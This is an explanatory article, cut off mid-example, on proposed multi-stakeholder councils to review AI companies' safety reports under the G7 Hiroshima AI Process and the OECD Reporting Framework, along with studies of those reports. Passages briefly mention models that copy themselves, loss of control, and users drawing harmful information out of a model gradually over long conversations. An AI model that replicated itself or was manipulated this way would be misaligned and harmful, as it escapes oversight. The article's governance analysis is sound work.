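# Multi-stakeholder review councils for AI safety disclosures

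## What is a review council for AI safety disclosures, and what would it review?

A review council for AI safety disclosures is a proposed advisory body that would assess these disclosures and report on them publicly. A safety disclosure here is any statement that a company publishes or files about the risks of its AI systems and how it manages them. The council is called multi-stakeholder because its members would come from several groups, typically governments, companies, civil society and researchers. Three researchers at Canadian institutes proposed the idea in June 2025 for reviewing companies' answers to the Reporting Framework, a voluntary questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. Nobody had set up such a council by early December 2026.

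If a company commits to the G7's Code of Conduct for AI developers and completes the scheme's questionnaire, the OECD currently lists it under a label called the HAIP Brand (short for Hiroshima AI Process) and shows its name, logo and report on a public website. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check whether the organisation is based in an eligible country, whether it has answered every question, and whether its links open, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". On its register of reports, the OECD adds that it does not review, screen or redact submissions, and that the brand neither endorses a company's practices nor certifies that the company follows the Code.

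Under the rules, the OECD may ask a company for supporting information that the public will not see, and may delist a company whose conduct does not match its report or that knowingly gave inaccurate information. But the rules don't assign anyone to look for mismatches, so presumably an outsider would have to notice one first.

### The G7, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. The presidency passes to a different country each year, and the government holding it hosts the summit and guides the agenda. The leaders' agreements are political promises that each country may or may not carry out under its own laws.

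The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that collects statistics, compares national policies and drafts recommendations for governments. It describes itself as a global policy forum that works with more than 100 countries (OECD, 2026). Unlike the G7, it has a permanent staff, so it can keep a scheme running after the government that started it hands over the G7 presidency.

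The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7 summit that Japan hosted in May 2023. Generative AI was spreading fast, and the leaders told their ministers to hold talks on it with the OECD before the end of the year. The talks produced a set of Guiding Principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and a more detailed Code of Conduct for developers. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates the code to 30 October 2023. The G7's digital ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

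The governments also promised in the Code to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable". After a ministerial meeting in Trento in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies applied the Code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it between July and September on 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The final version opened on 7 February 2025, fifteen months after the Code was published and around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

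The companies that would have to answer the questions played a large part in writing them. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names 17 members of the task force that informed the design. Fourteen are companies or parts of companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other three are a German research centre, a French measurement laboratory and SaferAI, a non-profit. Governments, academics and civil society groups also gave input. The companies' involvement probably helps explain why so many of them later took part. It is also one reason to have the reports read by people who did not help draft the form.

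### The Code of Conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. Its 11 numbered actions can be sorted into four groups.

Actions 1, 2 and 6 deal with danger and protection. Companies should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release. They should go on looking for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is out. And they should guard their systems against intruders and disloyal insiders, which includes guarding the model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model. Under action 1 the G7 lists the risks that testers should keep in view:

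- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- harm to health or safety, for instance through control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values
- an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity

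Actions 3, 4 and 5 cover disclosure. Companies should report publicly what each advanced system can and cannot do, share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics, and publish their policies for governing AI and managing its risks. Actions 7, 10 and 11 cover technical measures: watermarks or other marks of origin on AI-generated content, work on international standards, and safeguards for training data, personal data and intellectual property. Under actions 8 and 9, companies should prioritize research on reducing risk and AI for problems such as the climate crisis, health and education.

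This gives a reviewer many topics but very little to measure against. The text asks companies to act in a way "commensurate to the risks" and repeatedly uses phrases such as "where appropriate" and "where technically feasible". On testing, the G7 wants a mixture of internal and independent external tests at several checkpoints, especially before release. It does not specify how many outside testers are enough, how long they should have, or what result should delay a release. A reviewer would need a standard from elsewhere to judge whether a company had done enough.

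The G7 called the Code a "living document" and committed to reviewing it through consultations with many kinds of stakeholders. A body that proposed amendments would be consistent with the current text.

### The Reporting Framework

Version 1 of the OECD's questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven themes, based on the code's 11 actions.

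| Theme | Questions | Actions of the Code | Example of what a company explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How it defines and classifies AI risks; whether outside experts help to assess them |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How it limits access to unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether it publishes the results of safety tests |
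| Organisational governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | How it documents incidents and whether it reports them publicly |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Whether it uses watermarks or labels |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | What it spends effort on to reduce social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Which digital literacy schemes or development projects it supports |

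Most of the questions begin with "how" or "does your organization", and the company answers in its own words. Only one question has a yes-or-no field, and it covers whether the company uses incident reports to help identify risks. The reader's only assurance is a box the company ticks at the end to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI systems may take part if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental forum that now works jointly with the OECD), or in a country that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD publishes each report in full under the organisation's name. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes about three to four hours to complete. That is not long for a form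 that covers topics from insider threats to digital literacy, though a large company will already have much of the material.

It is unclear how strictly the OECD requires yearly reports. Under its rules, organisations "must" report at least every 12 months and may lose their listing if they don't, but when announcing version 2.0, the OECD (2026) only invited them to update. Version 2.0, released on 28 May 2026, keeps the seven themes and mixes tick-boxes with free text.

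### Who has reported

The OECD (2025) asked for the first reports by 15 April 2025 and accepted later ones as they came. The register holds 19 reports dated between mid-February and 23 April 2025, which made up the first publication. Six more followed, the last from the Indian technology company Infosys on 29 December, bringing the first round to 25. Nine of the 25 organisations were Japanese and seven American, according to the list in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The 25 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or Mistral AI, which had both sat on the task force.

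The OECD published the answers of 31 organisations under version 2.0 on 2 October 2026. Four more reports in November brought the total for that version to 35. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use it, but some, including Mistral AI and the French consultancy Capgemini, had still not filed by the end of November.

The mix of organisations has also changed. No French organisation reported in the first round, but ten of the 35 in the second are French, most of them small. This is most likely because France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched the new version in Paris. The register now includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in Korea that has reported twice, but no organisation from China. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations in the October batch build or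 deploy AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text.

So a council would read two different kinds of report. A handful come from developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and for these the council would ask whether the company can control hazards that nobody has fully measured. The rest come mostly from organisations that use other people's models or build on them. A hospital software firm, for example, might sensibly answer a question about risk by saying that it chooses its supplier carefully and keeps a human in charge of decisions.

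Yearly renewal has been patchy. According to the dates in the register, at least eight of the 25 first-round organisations had gone more than twelve months without a new report by the end of November 2026, including SoftBank, the Japanese developer Preferred Networks and the Israeli developer AI21. One or two may have a good reason. TELUS Digital, for example, did not report again, but its parent TELUS did. Readers cannot compare reports to see whether these companies' practices have improved since 2025, because each company has only one.

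### The proposal of June 2025

The essay *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) made the case for a council on 13 June 2025, days before Canada hosted that year's G7 summit. Matthew da Mota and Christo Hall worked on global AI risks at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Emily Osborne worked at the Canadian SHIELD Institute. It was not a good time for regulation, as governments were talking about adopting AI quickly and Canada's new AI minister had just said that the country would not introduce comprehensive rules on its own. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne therefore looked for something the G7 could do together that built on a scheme American companies had already joined.

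Besides the council, they suggested that G7 states should either require AI companies in their territory to report, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding, or set up their own compulsory schemes that fit with the OECD's.

Their argument for it starts with the HAIP brand, because a company can submit incorrect facts, or describe poor risk management, and still appear under the HAIP label. The authors grant that the OECD disclaims any endorsement, but they think companies want the listing anyway. That seems right, since a company would have little reason to display a logo that didn't benefit it. Their complaint combines two problems that need different remedies. Suppose a company reports that it spends two days before each release testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An expert could partly judge from the report alone whether two days is adequate,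 but verifying that the testing took place would require other evidence. The authors expect their two measures to create "an environment of verifiable information sharing", but they do not explain what evidence anyone would see beyond the published reports.

They gave the council four tasks.

**Synthesising good practice.** The council would publish reports that bring together the best practices it finds and make recommendations to participating companies. OECD staff already do some of this. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, note that the OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025, and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* promises another analysis of the reports that arrive by 15 January 2027. These analyses describe what companies report doing. The council would also judge which of those practices deserve copying and advise companies that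 fall short of them.

**Suggesting changes to the Code.** The G7 reserved the right to update its 11 actions but made no one permanently responsible for working out how. A council that read every report would see which actions companies interpret in incompatible ways and which recurring risks the Code doesn't address.

A council could help improve the questionnaire. The OECD revised it in 2026 without one, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries and advice from individual experts, but the new version still has gaps. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, points out that version 2.0 has no question about which risks a company faces or which measure addresses which risk. A company could therefore complete the form without naming any danger from its own systems. People who had to assess the answers would soon notice this gap.

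**Informing policy in G7 and OECD states.** The authors describe the Hiroshima process as an attempt to *harmonise* its members' standards and policies, which means making them the same or nearly so. The council would instead inform *interoperable* policies. Canada and Japan, for example, could keep different rules, and a company could still satisfy part of both with a single report. This goal is smaller and probably more realistic for countries that disagree about how much to regulate. The authors argue that the Hiroshima process had no mechanism for achieving either goal, apart from the effort to align the questionnaire with other reporting requirements.

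The authors write that neither suggestion would make the Framework binding on states. The council would be advisory, so governments and companies would be free not to act on its report. They present this as a piecemeal step suited to the politics of the time. They value the existing scheme for its structure and its support from states and companies, especially the United States and its leading developers, which in their view no other transparency initiative can match. The proposal depends on public advice from a credible body changing behaviour even when nobody has to follow it.

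The short essay devotes only a few sentences to the council. It describes the membership only as "multi-stakeholder", without settling how many seats there would be, who would fill them, or whether companies that file reports could judge their rivals. The council would "review, assess and inform", but the essay gives no criteria and does not decide whether the council would grade companies. It also does not mention money or choose an organisation to host the council. The essay asks the G7 to create the council, but the G7 has no staff to run it. The OECD has the staff, but it has told companies that it will not judge their answers.

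The G7 has since moved slightly in a different direction. In October 2026, its digital ministers discussed a high-level group on frontier AI as one option for closer coordination between governments, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The ministers also named the Reporting Framework among the existing work to draw on.

### What else a council might read

The Hiroshima reports give an overview of a company, but much of the detail a reviewer would want is in other documents. A *safety framework* is a company's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models, how it tests for them, and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. Action 5 of the Code calls for policies of this general kind. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model, with its test results, abilities and known limits, much as action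 3 describes. *Filings required by law* are documents a company must prepare for a public authority, and the public may never see them. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers of general-purpose models below the Act's "systemic risk" category must keep their evaluation results up to date but hand them over only on request, as *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) explains. The contents overlap a good deal. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that the French safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's rules and found that 80% of its questions touch on something the EU regime covers. Of those, 58% match strongly or partly, which is a little under half of the questionnaire.

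## What have the companies' reports shown so far?

Three teams studied the first round of reports. The OECD summarised them, academics in Japan interviewed the people who wrote them, and researchers at two American institutes read them and surveyed people who might use them. None of the teams checked whether the companies do what they report, but their work is still a fair test of how much a council could learn just by reading the reports.

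### How the studies worked

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, from September 2025, covers 20 submissions and describes the practices that organisations reported under each theme of the questionnaire. The OECD calls the findings "preliminary insights". It has a stake in them because it runs the scheme and wants more organisations to join. In its press release, the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", but the submissions show only that developers report taking such steps.

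For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed 11 of the framework's first 19 participants online in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers to the reporting form, and they spoke anonymously and as individuals. On 3 June, most of them met Japanese officials, members of Japan's AI Safety Institute and academics at the University of Tokyo to discuss the results.

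The 11 companies interviewed were all seven Japanese companies that had filed by then, plus Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. The team did not interview Anthropic or any participant from Germany, Canada, South Korea, Israel or Romania. All 11 are large firms, so the interviews are good evidence of how large companies, especially Japanese ones, experienced the form, but poor evidence about small ones. Several companies sometimes shared one call because of scheduling problems, and an employee is unlikely to admit in front of a competitor that their company's report is flattering.

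The broadest study is by Bogen and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital policy non-profit. They reviewed the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at companies that build or use AI.

The survey is the weakest part. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample consists of whoever was easy to reach. Researchers were the largest group. About half of respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. People in those networks probably follow AI policy more closely than most, so awareness among ordinary business users of AI is likely even lower. Apart from that share, the study gives almost no survey counts, so a reader can't tell whether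 a view came from three respondents or from 60.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports, and all three are donors to Brookings. One author, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The study discloses both facts and states that donations did not influence the findings. It is fairly blunt about how large companies answered, so there is no obvious sign of bias in their favour.

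The three studies also overlap, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be. Ema and her co-authors presented their results at an OECD workshop in June 2025, three months before the OECD published its analysis, and Bogen's team drew on both earlier studies.

### What companies report doing

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the September analysis, lists ten main findings. Many organisations report red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and many use AI tools to help test other AI systems. Developers of highly capable models report capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms concentrate on risks to society as a whole and have more advanced ways of evaluating them, while smaller organisations mostly look at risks in their own sector.

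Companies report standard software security measures, such as penetration tests, encryption and constant monitoring, and measures specific to AI, such as filtering training data and moderating a model's output. A few are looking into security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.

Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish model cards or system cards, while companies that sell to other businesses mostly put the same kind of information in contracts. A council that read only public documents would therefore learn least about the companies that sell to businesses, however good their practices were. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier analysis of the first 19 reports, found that information on training data was also uneven. Some developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, documented their data thoroughly, and others disclosed much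 less.

Companies often work with academics and governments but less with civil society. Most tell users, through policies or product design, that they are dealing with AI. Watermarks and other technical marks of origin were still being piloted, mainly by larger firms. Some organisations rely on outside audits or expert panels to check how they manage risk.

This would give a council a decent list of practices to consider, but the OECD didn't assess which of them work. Its summary also mostly uses words such as "many", "most" and "several" instead of numbers, so it's hard to tell whether a practice is common across the industry or limited to half a dozen firms.

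### Why the answers are hard to judge

The 24 reports total 500 pages, according to the page counts that Bogen and colleagues give in an annex. The shortest, from the tiny German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, is nine pages long, and the longest, from Microsoft, is 60. One person could read them all in a week or two, so volume would not be a problem for a council, at least at this scale.

A report's length is a poor guide to its content. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, filed ten pages. TELUS Digital filed 43, the second-longest report, and marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. No Japanese report was longer than 18 pages, while five of the six large American companies wrote 23 or more. Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed wanted a word or page limit because they found the long reports hard to read.

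A more serious difficulty is that the reports describe different things. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about particular models. Eight answered as AI developers, six as AI users, and the rest from a mixed or other position. Companies told the OECD that they had been unsure which approach it wanted. For example, a company that says it tests its models for dangerous abilities before release might spend a month on its flagship model and an afternoon on each of the others. If its answer is company-wide, readers can't tell, and they can't compare it with another company's answer about a single model.

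About a third of the organisations used links heavily. Some answered and linked to extra detail, but others gave only a link. Large firms with many public documents linked the most. Bogen and her co-authors find it paradoxical that the companies under the most scrutiny, which have the most resources to explain, may give less detail and send readers to documents they control.

Companies have reasonable grounds for linking to their safety frameworks instead of copying them into the reports. The frameworks are long and already public, the companies have other disclosure schemes to satisfy, and readers can follow a link. But a company can edit or delete a linked page at any time. A link in a report from April 2025 may now lead to text written a year later, and a reviewer would need a copy saved on the day of filing to see what had changed.

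The questionnaire caused some of the vagueness. Many questions asked whether an organisation does something, so companies could answer them fully without explaining how. On privacy, for example, companies tended to say they had policies, but few described how they hide personal details in training data or stop a model from revealing what it learned from users' prompts. They gave even less detail about who is responsible for a risk and what that person does about it. About a third of the organisations also referred back to their own earlier answers. This fits with several interviewees telling the Tokyo team that the questions overlapped and the form was too long.

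Even the more detailed reports had few numbers. Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, so readers learn that a test exists but not what it found. Most also didn't clearly separate procedures already in place from those they were piloting or planning. An incident team that is only planned does not yet protect anyone, and a council that praised it as good practice would be recommending something no one had tried.

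Bogen and her co-authors point out that the framework was meant to document companies' approaches, not to measure whether they work, so broad answers are to be expected. When an answer is vague, a reviewer cannot tell from the report alone whether the company has no real practice behind it or has a good one that the form never asked about.

### Five audiences

Differences in purpose explain part of the variation. Ema and colleagues found that companies had written for five audiences, with different weight on each.

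| Audience | Who they are | What the company hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | The G7 and the OECD's partners | Visibility, and a reputation for following global norms |
| Policymakers | Ministries, regulators, members of parliament | Trust, and some influence on future rules |
| Business partners | Corporate customers, outside developers | Clear contracts and a clear division of responsibility for risk |
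| The public | Citizens, shareholders, students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand |
| Its own staff | Employees | A shared understanding of how the company governs AI |

Safety reports differ by audience. A report for business customers describes testing procedures and risk controls in detail, because engineers and compliance officers will use it to choose a supplier. A report for the public explains abstract ideas through familiar examples and leaves out most of the procedure. If two companies ran the same check for leaks of personal data, but one listed the steps for its customers and the other gave the public two reassuring sentences, the first would look more careful. The difference between their reports would mostly reflect their intended readers.

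The interview team noticed that organisations used words such as "safety", "quality" and "transparency" to mean different things, which adds to the confusion. Companies that sell to other businesses also struggled because they had documents ready for clients but little practice in writing for consumers.

The team thought a separate questionnaire for each audience would make the form less flexible and less coherent. Instead, they proposed that each organisation state at the top of its report whom it is addressing, and they planned a glossary of common terms. Bogen's team also wants companies to name their audiences, and suggests a plain summary with technical annexes for expert readers. Naming the audience would help a reviewer avoid unfair comparisons but would not supply the missing details, so the annexes are probably more useful to a council.

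Some interviewees defended the looseness of the form. Its broad definition of "advanced AI systems" let companies report on small language models and AI agents without waiting for the OECD to revise the questions, and it let in organisations that a stricter form would have excluded. One participant replied that the scheme needs some consistency to stay credible. Companies' own interests also play a part. At the June meeting, for instance, some participants objected strongly to a sample ranking of the reports.

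### What participants gained

All three studies report that completing the form helps companies internally. To complete it, someone has to get engineers, lawyers and managers to agree on what the company does. According to the OECD, several participants were surprised by how much this clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Many of the Tokyo interviewees reported the same benefits, even those whose reports were written for outsiders.

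The same work was also the main burden. Several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to the departments involved and to coordinate them. Other companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, which was easier but presumably taught them less.

This evidence is limited because it is testimony from people who completed the reporting process, and most of the interviews were with people who had done the reporting themselves. Better coordination may lead to safer systems, but none of the studies identifies a safety practice that a company changed because it had to report. Bogen's team surveyed participating organisations on whether the process had helped to change their policies, with "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the choices, but the study gives no tally of the replies.

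A company also gets this benefit even if no one outside reads its report. That gives some companies a reason to continue, which helps the scheme survive. But it doesn't show that outside readers influence what companies do, and a council would depend on that influence.

Some participants also joined because they hoped that one report would eventually count towards their obligations in several countries. One interviewee thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors could strongly motivate companies, though at the time few people inside or outside the companies knew what the scheme was for. Bogen and her co-authors warn that if nobody can see how companies carry out what they describe, both readers and participants may come to treat the reports as another compliance chore or as public relations.

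### Who stayed out

Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the OECD's task force had filed by the time of Bogen's study. Reports covered Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI, as well as Google DeepMind through its parent. Those that had not filed included Meta, Mistral AI and the American software company Databricks. Companies were slightly less reluctant than the total suggests, because a few members of the task force are not companies. The Canadian software company OpenText has since filed under version 2.0.

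Bogen and colleagues give several reasons why others did not report. Some companies that use AI, or adapt other firms' models, thought the scheme was meant only for the developers of the underlying models. Small firms lacked staff, and some could not answer questions about data and safeguards because their suppliers held the information. Organisations from 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, were not eligible to report.

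The study also describes a problem with incentives. Companies with strong practices gain little from filing if outsiders can't tell their reports from weak ones, while companies with weak practices have reason to oppose any change that would make the difference visible. A council that could tell the two apart would reward the stronger companies but might lead the weaker ones, whose practices most need attention, to stop participating.

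The first round therefore consists of organisations that volunteered, most of them large. Eighteen of the 24 had 250 or more employees, and only three had fewer than ten. The reports cannot support claims about the AI industry in general, and they are least informative about companies that would rather not discuss their risks.

### The reports of 2026

The OECD has not yet published its full review of the reports filed under version 2.0. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gave the cut-off as 1 September 2026, but the OECD has since moved it to January 2027. Its staff published two short posts, on 23 November and 1 December, about the 31 reports released in October. These appear to be the only analyses of the new reports so far.

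Participants in the first round had asked for structured answers. The OECD points out that the tick-boxes in the new format let readers see how many organisations report a practice as well as how they carry it out.

In the December post on AI agents, 20 of the 26 organisations that build or use agents report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 describe how they cover agents when they manage risk over a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, which includes the model, the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees that checks what each AI tool could do without a human, according to the OECD.

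Those numbers are more useful to a council than anything from the first round. An agent built on a well-tested model can still do damage if it has access to a company's payment system, so a reviewer could reasonably ask the other 18 organisations why they did not describe a wider assessment. The counts are based on what companies report about themselves, so some of the 18 may carry out a wider assessment and not have mentioned it.

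At least 15 organisations have now answered both versions, so readers can look for changes within a company for the first time. The reports are far apart for such a fast-moving field. OpenAI's April 2025 report remained its latest on the OECD's register until October 2026, and some of the Tokyo interviewees had already doubted whether yearly updates were the right frequency. The change of format also makes comparison harder, because readers have to compare a box ticked in 2026 with a paragraph written in 2025, and a new tick may only mean that the company was asked the question for the first time.

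## What would a council assess, and how?

Da Mota and colleagues wanted a council to assess companies' reports but did not specify what it would test them for. A council could apply four tests, though neither the OECD nor da Mota and colleagues divide the work this way. A company could pass one test and fail the next. For example, it might answer every question in full but describe safeguards that would not work, or describe excellent safeguards that its staff skip whenever a launch is late.

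| Test | What the reviewer asks | Evidence needed | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Did the company answer the question? | The published answer and any page it links to | Knowledge of the questionnaire |
| Comparability | Can a reader set the answer beside another company's? | The published answers of both companies | Knowledge of how AI companies differ in role and size |
| Adequacy | Would the practice control the risk if the company carried it out as described? | A detailed description and a benchmark | Technical knowledge of the risk concerned |
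| Accuracy | Does the company carry out the practice? | Internal records, interviews, repeated tests | Auditing skills as well as technical knowledge |

The tests lower in the table take much more effort. A council could probably apply the first two tests to every report in a few weeks. It could test adequacy only where it had the right specialists, and accuracy only where a company opened its records or another body had already inspected them.

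### Completeness and comparability

OECD staff already check that a company has responded to every question, so a council would assess whether the responses answer the questions. In the first round, for example, companies tended to respond to a question about personal data only by saying that they had a privacy policy, which does not answer it. A careful reader can spot such non-answers without technical training.

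A council should treat a company's admission that it has not done something as a complete answer. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) advises companies that readers value an admission that something is "not yet implemented". A company that says it had no outside testing this year has told readers what they wanted to know. If a council marked it down at this stage, other companies would learn to be vaguer.

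Companies can also produce complete answers with little effort. In the same handbook, Koichi Takagi of the Japanese telecoms company KDDI describes giving the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked the drafts. This is a sensible way to save time, but a full set of answers is therefore weak evidence of how much attention a company gives to risk.

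The OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, the web page introducing the scheme, lists comparability as one of the scheme's aims. To be comparable, an answer would have to state its scope, the company's role, and whether the practice is already in place, which many of the first reports left unclear. It should also give the date of the practice. If a company leaves any of this out, the council can record the answer as not comparable, even if it knows nothing about what happens inside the company.

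Some of the failures would come from the questionnaire itself. If 20 of 35 companies left out the same detail, the council should ask the OECD to add a question about it. Bogen and colleagues also suggest letting readers filter the reports by type of organisation, size and topic. A council could likewise compare hospital software firms with each other and frontier developers with each other.

### Adequacy

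The Code of Conduct sets almost no measurable standards, so a reviewer judging adequacy would have to take a benchmark from published technical advice, the company's own promises, or the practices of similar companies. Comparison with similar companies is the weakest benchmark, because a poor practice looks acceptable if all of them share it.

One benchmark a council could use today is advice on how to test models. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has published recommendations for developers who build safety tests. Anthropic recommends testing long conversations as well as single questions, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. It wants developers to check AI graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty, and document the set-up so that others can repeat the test. It also recommends measuring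 how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

A council could turn each of these into a question for a company that reports testing, but interpreting the answers would take subject knowledge. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 99% of questions about suicide. Anthropic points out that a model can score well on refusals while failing to direct a person in crisis towards help, so a reviewer who knows the subject would ask what the model did for the people it refused. In biology, the reviewer would need to know which details of a procedure are hard to find and which are in any textbook.

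The benchmark has limits too. It comes from a company whose own reports the council would be reading. It also covers how to build a test but not what result is good enough for release, so a reviewer would still have to decide that.

A council should judge adequacy and completeness separately. The French non-profit SaferAI scored companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A score of 0% meant that the framework did not mention a principle, and 100% meant that the company had put it into practice in an exemplary way. A low score could mean a weak safeguard or just a short document, and Google DeepMind objected that the study had not taken all of the company's safety work into account. A council could avoid this problem by allowing three verdicts on adequacy: adequate, inadequate and "cannot tell". Many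 of the first reports were so vague that "cannot tell" would probably be the most common verdict.

### Accuracy

To verify that a company does what it describes, the council would need evidence beyond the company's own public statement. This could be dated records of tests, interviews with the staff who ran them, or a repeat of the tests by someone else.

Even before the question of access, a council would need claims specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but was writing for herself. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence about risk, and publish as much of it as they can, before anyone talks about auditing.

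Her point also applies to the Hiroshima reports. No record could disprove a claim that a company works with outside experts "where appropriate", but a single email could disprove a claim that outside testers had ten working days with the final version of each flagship model. A council can sort claims into these two kinds from the public text alone. This would show which claims can be checked, though not whether they are true, and companies might write more precisely if they knew that someone was counting the claims of each kind.

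Bogen and colleagues propose another step that requires no inspection. They want companies to disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked, along with the auditor's name, the date, and the findings. The council could then mark each answer as audited or self-reported.

### A checklist for reviewers

Bogen and colleagues list seven sub-questions that companies could address when describing how they identify and evaluate risks. They meant these to guide people filling in the form, but the questions would also work for people reading it. The table turns five of them into a checklist, and its last two columns illustrate how a council could go on to assess each item for adequacy and accuracy.

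| Item | What a complete answer covers | Question about adequacy | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company prioritises risks | The method, and an example of a risk that ranked high and one that ranked low | Would the method rank a rare catastrophe above a common nuisance? | The company's list of risks, with the dates of changes |
| Whether safety teams are independent of product teams | Whom the safety team reports to and who sets its budget | Can a product manager overrule the team? | Interviews with safety staff |
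| Who can stop a release | The role, and how a worried employee reaches that person | Does that person lose a bonus if the release is late? | Minutes of a decision to delay a release |
| Where in the life cycle reviews take place | Each stage, and the role responsible | Does one review come early enough to change the design? | Dated approvals, set beside release dates |
| Board oversight | What the board receives and how often | Does the board see bad results or only summaries? | Board papers |

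The item on stopping a release is probably the most useful of the five. Bogen and colleagues describe it as decision-making authority and "escalation paths" for high-risk situations. Most large companies can name a committee with this power, so naming one doesn't separate strong companies from weak ones. One dated example of the committee delaying a release, with the reason, would be better evidence than a page about its membership.

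Independence is harder to judge. A safety team that reports directly to the chief executive may still yield every time, while a team inside a product division may have a manager who listens. The reporting line is worth recording, but it is not proof either way.

The other two sub-questions are about the types of harm the company's governance covers, from everyday harms to those specific to frontier models, and any measures it takes beyond the legal minimum. Reviewers could easily add the first to the checklist. The second is difficult to use across borders because the legal minimum differs by country, so the same measures could exceed it in one country and only meet it in another.

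The checklist would also need a lighter version for small companies. A consultancy with nine employees has no separate safety team and perhaps no board that discusses safety. It should be able to write "not applicable", give a one-sentence reason, and still pass the completeness test. Bogen and colleagues warn that requiring too much detail could deter small companies from reporting at all.

### A worked example

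This example uses the question of how a company evaluates the risks of an AI system before releasing it. Both answers are invented, but each follows a pattern that Bogen and colleagues found among the published reports. The judgments on them are illustrative.

The first company, which develops frontier models, answers briefly that before release it tests each major model for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological weapons and offensive hacking. It adds that its own teams and outside experts attack the model to find weaknesses, and it links to its safety framework and system cards.

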